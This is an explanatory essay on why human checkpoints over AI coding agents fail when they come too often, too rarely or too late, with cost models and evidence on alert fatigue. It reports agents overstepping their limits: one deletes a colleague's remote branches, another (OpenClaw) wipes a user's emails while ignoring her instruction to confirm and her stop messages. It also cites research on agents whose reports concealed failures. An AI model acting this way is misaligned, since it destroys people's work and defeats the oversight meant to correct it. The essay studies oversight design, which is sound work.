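# When human oversight of AI agents fails: checks that come too often, too rarely or too late

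## What a checkpoint is and the ways it can fail

An AI agent pursues a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions can do damage, so the people who build and use agents usually have a person review the work at certain points and decide whether it should continue. This is one kind of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses that term for all the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, most systems in production have such review points, and developers have to decide where to put them and how much the agent may do in between. Even when the reviewer is competent and willing, this arrangement can fail because the agent's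 requests come too often, too rarely or too late.

### A cleanup in ten steps

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository; developers keep local copies on their own machines and share a remote copy on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick some out, and issued a delete. The user may have meant only the local copies. With some invented detail, the run might go like this:

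1. The agent reads the request and looks through the repository.
2. It refreshes its list of the branches on the server.
3. It lists every branch, local and remote.
4. It checks which branches developers have already merged into the main line.
5. It looks up the date of the last change on each branch.
6. It deletes the merged local branches.
7. It writes a pattern meant to match old remote branches: a name that begins with "feature", and no change for ninety days.
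8. It applies the pattern and gets forty names.
9. It deletes those forty branches from the server.
10. It reports that the cleanup is done.

Suppose six of the forty branches hold a colleague's unmerged work. Nothing before step 6 can hurt anyone. In step 6, the plain delete command in Git, the version-control program, refuses to delete a local branch with unmerged work. The remote deletion in step 9 has no such safeguard, and whether anyone can reverse it depends on the branch. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a restore button for branches that belonged to a closed pull request (a proposal to merge). A branch that never had a pull request can be recovered only if somebody still has the commits, and TheServerSide advises trying soon, before Git's housekeeping removes them. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with reasonable effort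 or expense. Step 9 may be irreversible for some of the forty branches and a nuisance for the rest.

The mistake and the damage happened at different steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where its cause was introduced. The paper applies this distinction to the whole life of a system, from training to maintenance, but it also works within a single run. Here the agent took "old branches" to include the remote ones at step 1, or at step 7 at the latest, and the loss came at step 9. A check at any point between the mistake and the loss could have prevented the loss.

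### Four places where a person can act

A checkpoint is a point in the agent's sequence of actions at which the agent, or the software around it, asks a person to look and decide. (Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, also uses the word for a saved state of the files to which the user can return. As Anthropic notes there, returning to one does not undo changes made by shell commands, so it would not bring back the forty branches.)

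The earliest checkpoint is plan approval, where a person decides on the intended steps before the agent starts. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the user sees a list of steps in plain language, can edit it, and must accept it before anything runs. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues argue in *Magentic-UI* (2025) that clearing up a misunderstanding at this stage is far easier than correcting it afterwards, since a run can last hours. If the plan for the cleanup had included the words "local and remote", the user could have struck out "and remote". The plan could not have shown the forty names, because they did not exist until step 8. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may just be wrong more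 often.

An approval request is a checkpoint during the run at which the agent stops and cannot take one particular action until the person says yes. An approval request before step 9 would show the user the actual names.

The person can also intervene, which means stopping or correcting the agent while it is running, without being asked. In Magentic-UI, for example, the user can pause the work at any moment or take over the agent's browser. An intervention is not a checkpoint, because nothing prompts the person to look. It works only if the person happens to be watching, and they may have only a second or two to act between steps 8 and 9.

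The last type is end review, a single check of the finished work. This is often enough for edits to files under version control, because the reviewer can read the changes and reverse them. For users who prefer to review this way, Anthropic recommends a Claude Code mode that accepts edits without asking. But someone who reviews the cleanup after step 10 has only a list of deleted branches, or perhaps only the agent's claim that all went well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

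Stops by the agent and stops by a person catch different problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared 500,000 interruptions by users of Claude Code with 500,000 completed turns, using Claude to classify the reasons. When the agent stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of its stops were to seek approval or confirmation before an action. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. An agent stops when a rule requires it or when its own output indicates doubt, so one that has confidently misread "old branches" will stop only if a rule requires it. A person can stop the run in that case, but only after seeing the mistake.

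An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that decides on an agent's actions in place of a person. As of late 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions start with one by default. Reading files and editing within the project mostly go ahead without review, and a second model judges most of the remaining actions. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software escalates, meaning it passes the next action to the user instead of automatically allowing or blocking it. The user might see none of the ten steps. Anthropic gives the remote deletion as one example of what the reviewer should block.

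### What a check needs in order to prevent harm

A check prevents harm only if it meets four requirements: it comes before the harm, the person attends to it, the person can judge it, and a "no" takes effect. If each requirement were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the check would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The actual rate could be higher or lower because the requirements may not be independent. For example, a tired person is probably less attentive and judges worse at the same time.

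*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, psychology and law to reach a similar list. It proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. This is a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result. The paper treats timing as part of causal power, because an override that is available for a split second may not count as an override. Separating the two is useful because a designer can move a checkpoint earlier or later without changing anything else about it.

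Judging a request is hard when it leaves out information the user needs. The command at step 9 clearly deletes branches, but it doesn't show whether those branches matter to anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a report to an auditor who should receive only summary totals. The recipient is right and the request looks routine, but earlier steps make it forbidden.

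The last requirement failed in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta (OECD, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026). Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it did not. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue describes being unable to stop it from a phone and having to run to the computer it was on. Yue was paying attention and knew what was wrong, but the messages telling the agent to stop had no effect.

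### Too frequent, too rare, too late

Three failures follow from where the checks sit, with the person and the system otherwise unchanged.

Checks are too frequent when there are so many that people stop giving each one the attention it needs. If the agent had asked permission at every step, the user would have approved eight requests before the one that mattered, and seven of those eight were for steps that deleted nothing. After a week of such runs, the user approves out of habit. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them unneeded. Approval fatigue is the same decline in a person who answers an agent's approval requests.

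Checks are too rare when errors go unseen in the gaps between them. A long gap also leaves the user unprepared to judge the agent's work at the next check. A user who has looked at nothing since step 1 and is shown forty names at step 9 has no idea how the agent arrived at them.

Checks are too late when the decision arrives after the harm and leaves nothing to prevent.

Whether a check comes too late is separate from how often checks occur. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents a dilemma about frequency, in which too many prompts make users approve by reflex and too few let irreversible damage through. But a single request just before the remote deletion is in time, even though checks could hardly be rarer. If the agent instead makes a request at each of the first eight steps and the ninth is reviewed only afterwards, the checks are frequent but the last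 one is still late.

Oversight often fails for reasons unrelated to when or how often checks happen. The reviewer may lack the expertise to see that a pattern is too broad. They may have no authority to refuse, or only a button that does nothing, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. They may also have an incentive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues warn against reviewers who benefit from the output they approve, and against productivity targets that penalise scrutiny. A rough test for these cases is to imagine the same request reaching the same person on a quiet morning, well before the harm, with the work fresh in their mind. If their answer would still be wrong, or would still change nothing, moving the checkpoint will not help. Yue's emails are an example of this kind of failure.

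Lacking authority and lacking understanding are not entirely separate problems. In a drone-oversight study, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about what people felt, but it suggests that taking away someone's authority may also weaken their understanding of what is going on.

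Some cases fit two of the three categories. Suppose the cleanup is one of several hundred jobs, and the software holds the deletion for two hours, then runs it unless someone objects. The request goes out in good time, but it is queued behind two hundred others, and the user reaches it after three hours and says no. The answer came too late because there were so many other requests. Fewer requests would have fixed this, and a longer deadline might have too, if the user still had any attention left on reaching it. I would therefore file this case under "too frequent", though the deadline rule is partly to blame. According to Anthropic, unattended runs of Claude Code follow the opposite rule. The software denies a call that needs approval unless a rule or program set up beforehand approves it. Under a rule like that, a late answer leaves the cleanup unfinished, but the colleague loses nothing.

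### Counting what a check catches

Three terms describe how a check performs. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful or wrong before review. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops, out of those the reviewer sees. A false alarm is a request or warning about an action that was acceptable. The counts below are for 10,000 actions shown to an automated reviewer, with an assumed base rate of 1%.

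| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches 83 of the 100 unacceptable actions. The 40 false alarms are only 0.4% of the acceptable actions, but they make up a third of everything the reviewer stops. If only 0.1% of actions were unacceptable, the same reviewer would catch about 8 of them and still raise 40 false alarms, so five in six stops would be mistaken. If a person had to approve all 10,000 actions in the table, 9,900 of the requests would be false alarms.

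The 83% and 0.4% figures come from Anthropic's tests of its automated reviewer. The 0.4% is based on 10,000 real actions, but the 83% is based on only 52 dangerous actions. The reviewer missed about nine of those, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to three in ten.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The comparison does not include false-alarm rates, and a catch rate alone can be misleading because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may check more carefully when the repository is theirs.

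## When a check is worth the interruption

A reviewer who stops only one dangerous command in seven can still be worth asking, provided the command could do enough damage and the question costs little. The answer depends on the chance p that the action is wrong, the catch rate d, the loss L that a refusal would avoid, and the cost c of stopping to ask. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

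p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), a wrong action does $500 of damage (L), and each request costs $1 (c). A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong actions (d = 0.9) saves 0.005 × 0.9 × $500 = $2.25 per request, more than twice the cost. A reviewer who catches 15%, close to the rate of Anthropic's paid testers, saves about $0.38 per request, for a net loss of about $0.62. The break-even catch rate is c / (p × L), which is 40% here.

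L covers only the damage that a "no" can still prevent. For an edit that Git can restore, L may be a few minutes of work. For a check that comes after the remote branches have been deleted, L is close to zero, however good the reviewer is. Both p and L vary a lot within one run. Listing the branches in the cleanup can't do any damage, so asking for approval isn't worthwhile at any catch rate. If the remote deletion has a 5% chance of being wrong, the careful reviewer's check is worth $22.50.

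Reviewers also refuse good actions. Let f be the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses and G the cost of each such refusal, such as the time it takes to explain the task again. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

With f = 2.5% and G = $20, wrong refusals cost about $0.50 per request, which reduces the careful reviewer's net gain from $1.25 to $0.75. Refusing everything would save $2.50 per request but cost $20.90.

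Refusal rates from real use set an upper limit on p × d, because they include wrong refusals as well as right ones. At the 3% refusal rate for single actions in Claude Code, p × d is at most 0.03, so a request that costs $1 breaks even only if a wrong action does at least $33 of avoidable damage on average. At the 39% rate for plans, a $1 request could break even at $2.60 of avoidable damage. Reading a plan takes longer, but even at $5 a reading the break-even damage is only about $13. The figures for plans are minimums, since some refused plans were probably fine.

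### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set out this kind of calculation in 1999. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

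Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wanted the action or did not. If q is the probability that the user wanted it, then

value of acting = q × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − q) × (value of an unwanted action)

and the value of doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against q, these are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold above which the program should act. Asking the user adds a third line. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is usually worse than simply doing it. With asking included there are two thresholds: the program does nothing at low q, asks in the middle range and acts at high q.

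The same comparison works for an agent's action. Take L = $500 and c = $1 as before, let abandoning a good action cost $20, and ignore wrong refusals. The best choice then depends on the chance that the action is wrong:

| Catch rate | Let it run | Ask a person | Drop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.2% | 0.2% to 27% | above 27% |
| 0.15 | below 1.3% | 1.3% to 4.3% | above 4.3% |

When the reviewer is weak, fewer actions are worth asking about. The agent does better to take slightly doubtful actions without asking. It should drop seriously doubtful ones rather than ask, because the reviewer would probably approve them.

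Horvitz also let the values vary with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm. Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service, found that they spent more time on longer messages, and used the result to delay LookOut's offers until the user was likely to be ready.

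The framework has no term for a user who gives the wrong answer. This hardly matters for a calendar, where the question concerns the user's own wishes, but a request to approve a shell command concerns consequences the user may not know. The framework also treats the value of asking as fixed in advance, whereas Anthropic reports that the testers' catch rate fell as prompts accumulated. Each request therefore makes later ones less effective. If one request lowers the catch rate by a tenth of a percentage point on each of the next hundred, and each of those has an expected loss of $2.50, the request costs $0.25 on top of c.

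The calculation also handles only one decision at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that such models do not extend to long tasks, where steps depend on one another and losses accumulate. If an agent misreads "old branches" at step 1, it builds every later step on that mistake, so L depends on how much work the agent has done since the last check. The choice then becomes how far apart to space the checks.

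### What an interruption costs

At $100 an hour, the $1 in the example buys 36 seconds of a person's time. Reading and answering a request may take ten of those seconds. The rest of c comes from waiting, returning to other work, and mistakes made while resuming that work.

How long an agent waits for an answer depends mostly on whether anyone is available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. If the person is available in any given period with probability a, the expected wait is 1/a periods. If each period of waiting costs w and the person's answer carries a fee η, a successful search saves η + w/a. With η at $0.50 and w at $0.20, an answer costs $0.70 from someone who is always available and $2.50 from someone who is available one period in ten. In the paper's optimal policy, the agent searches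 until a certain number of attempts have failed and then asks. It may keep searching while the person is away, as long as another attempt is worth its cost. Searching cannot replace an approval, because the agent needs the person's decision. But if the agent has other steps to do in the meantime, the wait costs less.

How long people take to resume their work after an interruption depends on when it comes. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) had twelve people plan routes, edit documents and sort email. A window with a news article covered their work, and they had to choose a title for the article before going on. Iqbal and Bailey had already measured pupil size to find where mental effort was lowest and highest in each task. In the editing task, it was lowest after the last correction, before the person reached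 for the save command, and highest between placing the cursor and typing. People took 2.06 seconds to resume after interruptions at low-effort moments, compared with 6.69 at high-effort moments and 5.66 at random ones. They also rated the interruptions at low-effort moments as less annoying, though with only twelve people that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The same researchers later tried to automate the timing. Their program, described in Iqbal and Bailey (2010), *Oasis*, monitors what the user does on the computer and holds a notification until the next break in the work. Breaks come in three sizes. For a programmer, a fine break is switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one is moving to another source file, and a coarse one is switching to an unrelated program. In their experiments, interruptions at coarser breaks were less disruptive.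 But the program has to recognise the breaks, and the statistical models in Iqbal and Bailey (2007), *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found them reasonably well but did worse than expected at telling the sizes apart.

Software that applied this to approval requests would have to track the person's task as well as the agent's. The agent can conveniently stop at the end of a stage in its work, but the person may then be halfway through a sentence. Holding the request until the person finishes makes the agent wait longer, which is worthwhile only if the delay is short or the agent has something else to do.

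It is less clear whether the benefit holds outside the laboratory. Earlier experiments had found that people resumed work quickly when interrupted as they switched between applications. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* studied such interruptions in an ordinary office and found that people took longer to resume after the more acceptable ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible explanation is that people accept an interruption more readily when they are in no hurry to get back, in which case the time to resume is a poor measure of how disruptive an interruption is in an office.

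If the person turns to something else, a few seconds' delay is a small part of the cost. Studies reviewed in *Oasis* found that people take between 10 and 25 minutes to recover from an interruption and resume what they were doing. At $100 an hour, that time costs $17 to $42, far more than the $2.50 that even a perfect reviewer could save in the example. The same request can therefore be well worth making when the person is watching the agent, but clearly not when they are writing something else.

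Very short interruptions can cause errors too. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task of seven steps in a fixed order, whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about letters and digits on a screen, but nothing on it showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box. When this took 4.4 seconds on average, they went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately afterwards, against 1.8% otherwise. When it took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The interruptions made students lose their place in the sequence but didn't make them worse at the choices themselves, and the effect was gone by the second step after the interruption.

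Answering "yes" to a permission prompt takes about as long as those interruptions. If the effect carried over in full, a hundred prompts would cause two to four extra slips in the person's other work. It probably doesn't, because a programmer can look at the file and see where the work stopped. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier experiments mostly found the reverse pattern, in which people were slower to resume but made no extra errors. They suggest that richer displays helped people reconstruct their place. Interruptions can even reduce errors when attention would otherwise have declined. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall harm to the outcome in an experiment on choices.

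On these figures, a well-placed request to someone who returns straight to work costs only 45 to 70 cents, not counting any waiting. That covers ten seconds to answer, two to seven seconds to resume and a 2% to 4% chance of a slip that costs $5 to fix. The estimate is rough and leaves out annoyance. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured annoyance and anxiety alongside speed and errors in an experiment with 50 people. Interruptions during a task raised completion time by up to 27%, and errors and anxiety by up to a factor of two. A user who finds the prompts irritating enough can turn them off, losing the worthwhile checks along with the rest.

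### How often users choose to be asked

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, shows how Claude Code users set the frequency of checks for themselves. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning the agent never waited for manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also intervened more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

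Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal data are consistent with this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

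A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), adds some support. In the about 400,000 sessions it covers, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, users who knew the subject well reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. People who know what they want can evidently steer an agent without approving every command. However, expertise in that report means knowledge of the task at hand, and someone can run 750 sessions without gaining much of it.

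The finding could also mean that users are growing complacent. On this reading, they stop checking because nothing has gone wrong so far, and their extra interventions do not make up for the missing approvals. The Decoder covered the February study under a less reassuring heading, which said that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at a rate of 9%, about ten turns in eleven pass without an intervention.

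Some of the rise would occur even if users watched no more closely. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, but without approval requests, the same correction counts as an intervention. If this were the whole explanation, users would have to intervene in about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% without it, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. That gap is large, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

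Turns also differ in length. In the June report, each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and each prompt from an expert to about twelve. If the same were true of new and experienced users, intervening in 5% of turns for new users would mean 1 intervention per 100 actions, and 9% for experienced users would mean 0.75. The rate per turn would nearly double while the rate per action fell by a quarter. The comparison is loose because it again substitutes expertise for experience, but it shows how much the result depends on whether interventions are counted per turn or per action.

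An intervention also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught something dangerous, since many users step in only to supply missing context. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with several coding agents, includes one in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. Such a session raises the count of corrections but doesn't show that the user would notice a bad deletion.

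The evidence that experienced users supervise differently is stronger than the evidence that they supervise better. They intervene more often, so they are unlikely to have simply stopped looking. But we can't infer much about d from this, because Anthropic counted how often users intervened and not how often they should have. A user could be quick to redirect clumsy work and still miss a destructive command in the middle of a long run.

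Product design also shaped the figures. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so every new user began with frequent checks and could only reduce them. The June report added new measures but did not update the two trends. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The automated reviewer is now the default, so a session without manual approvals no longer reflects the same choice by the user.

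Turning off approval prompts can be reasonable when the checks cost more than they save. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with a total expected loss of $2,500, and 50 of them account for $2,000 of that loss. Each approval request costs $1, and the tired user has a catch rate of 0.15. Asking about all 1,000 actions costs $1,000 and saves $375, so the user is $625 better off with full auto-approval. Asking about only the 50 risky actions costs $50 and saves $300, which is $250 better than no checks, but a user who can only turn all prompts on or off doesn't have that option.

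## Too frequent: why people stop attending to repeated alerts

The user with a catch rate of 0.15 in the last example is tired, and may have caught far more at the start of the day. Most research on this kind of decline is older than AI agents and comes from studies of hospitals, control rooms and web browsers. Researchers call it alert fatigue, but the term covers at least four mechanisms with different remedies. Any of the four could lead the user in the branch cleanup to approve deleting the forty remote branches.

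| Mechanism | How the user comes to approve the deletion | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The prompt looks like hundreds of earlier ones, and the user barely looks at it | A changing appearance, time without prompts |
| Learned expectation | The user sees the prompt but assumes it is harmless, as nearly all the others were | Fewer false alarms |
| Overload | Thirty other requests are waiting, and the user has two minutes | Fewer requests at once, more time or more people |
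| Missing rare targets | The user reads the names but almost never finds a problem, and overlooks this one | A larger share of real problems, practice with feedback |

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector raises an alert on 90% of harmful actions and 5% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The detector raises alerts on 90 of those and on 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable actions. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or about 1.8%, are for harmful actions.

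Catching more harmful actions would hardly change this. Even if the detector caught all of them, only 2.0% of alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 15%, because acceptable actions far outnumber harmful ones and trigger nearly all the alerts.

Whether ignoring such alerts is irrational depends on what a missed one costs. Suppose that opening an alert costs $1 of someone's time and reliably shows whether it is real. Opening all 5,085 costs $5,085. If each harmful action does $500 of damage, opening them all prevents $45,000 of damage, and ignoring them is a serious mistake. If each does $20 of damage, opening them prevents only $1,800, and the person is right to ignore them all. The break-even point is about $57 of damage per harmful action. Someone who doesn't bear the loss has a private reason to ignore every alert, whatever the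 total damage.

Opening a random few alerts makes no sense in either case, but people may do something close to it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful, as a possible explanation for low response rates. Someone who matched exactly would open one alert in 57 and find one or two of the 90 real ones. Opening only some alerts is sensible if their content shows which are more likely to be real, but many alerts don't show this.

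### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may interact with another drug, trigger an allergy or exceed a safe dose. The doctor can usually override the alert and prescribe anyway. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

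In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Doctors often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before, or that they would monitor the patient. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital data systems, also notes that an override may simply reflect a duplicate message or a known exception.

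But an expectation that is right on average still leads to mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from primary-care practices whose software had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. Some of the others put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often, so the share for all doctors may differ.

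If doctors ignore alerts because most are false, changing how they look won't help much. The hospital has to remove or correct the rules that produce the false ones. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types of alert that doctors often override for good reason, such as warnings about duplicate drugs.

### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Unlike a learned expectation, it can develop even when every warning is true. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in activity in visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning.

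In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the process for longer, scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed between showings, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. Brain responses and eye movements declined within each day and over the week, but less for the changing warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline.

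A scanner can't show whether people act on a warning, so the same researchers ran a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging their credit card, and had used a quiz to check that they knew all four. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for these permissions. After three weeks, those who saw a fixed warning rejected 55%, and those who saw a changing one rejected 76%.

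The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those warnings listed a forbidden permission, so neither too many alerts nor too few real ones explains the decline. Some of the decline could have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, since the researchers had secretly made sure the apps were safe. But both groups had the same chance to learn this. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented 21 of the 32 percentage points of decline, which is hard to explain without habituation.

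Habituation can also keep people from noticing that a message has changed. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

The clinical evidence is less clear. Ancker and colleagues looked for the same decline in six new reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or a screening test. Only the flu-vaccine reminder showed an early peak followed by a drop, and patients who came late in the season had probably already had the vaccine. But the clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to the format before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35%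 over 36 weeks.

### More alerts than anyone can handle

Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, so busier clinicians were not simply less responsive.

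If acceptance drops 30% with each additional reminder, adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, even if that reminder were as useful as the other three. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. The calculation assumes that giving one clinician more reminders would lower acceptance as much as the differences between clinicians suggest, which an observational study can't establish. The clinicians with the most reminders may have had the most complicated patients.

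Ancker and colleagues count uninformative alerts as a cause of overload because clinicians have to sort through them. Clinicians may also override repeats because they have learned that a repeat rarely contains anything new. They overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Under either explanation, the study supports no longer showing clinicians a reminder they have already answered for that patient.

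Control rooms have numerical limits for alarm overload. Two widely used guides are *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191 after the engineering equipment users' association that publishes it, and the American standard ISA 18.2. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the guides recommend an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes and treat more than two as poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond. The figure doesn't transfer directly to other work. If an approval request takes 30 seconds to judge, the same reasoning allows up to twenty in ten minutes, provided the person does nothing else.

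Real plants often far exceed these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. It also describes the explosions in September 1998 at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people and injured eight. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms. In one incident, the system produced 8,500 alarms at twelve a minute. On ordinary days there were only 300 to 400, well below the industry average, so overload may not have been the only reason operators ignored them.

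A few faulty alarms can cause most of the alerts. At a petrochemical plant described in the same briefing, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26%.

### Rare targets

People also miss things they are looking for if those things are rare. Radiologists had raised this concern before Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested it in 2005. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes their finding that people become far more likely to miss targets as targets become rarer. Later studies have found this "low-prevalence effect" in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

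*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that targets appear in well below 1% of images in real cancer screening and baggage checks.

One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they shift their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. When targets are rare, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence. This reduces false alarms but causes more misses, which is worse overall when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Another explanation is that people stop concentrating. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily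 missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Wandering attention is also a problem in long, uneventful monitoring.

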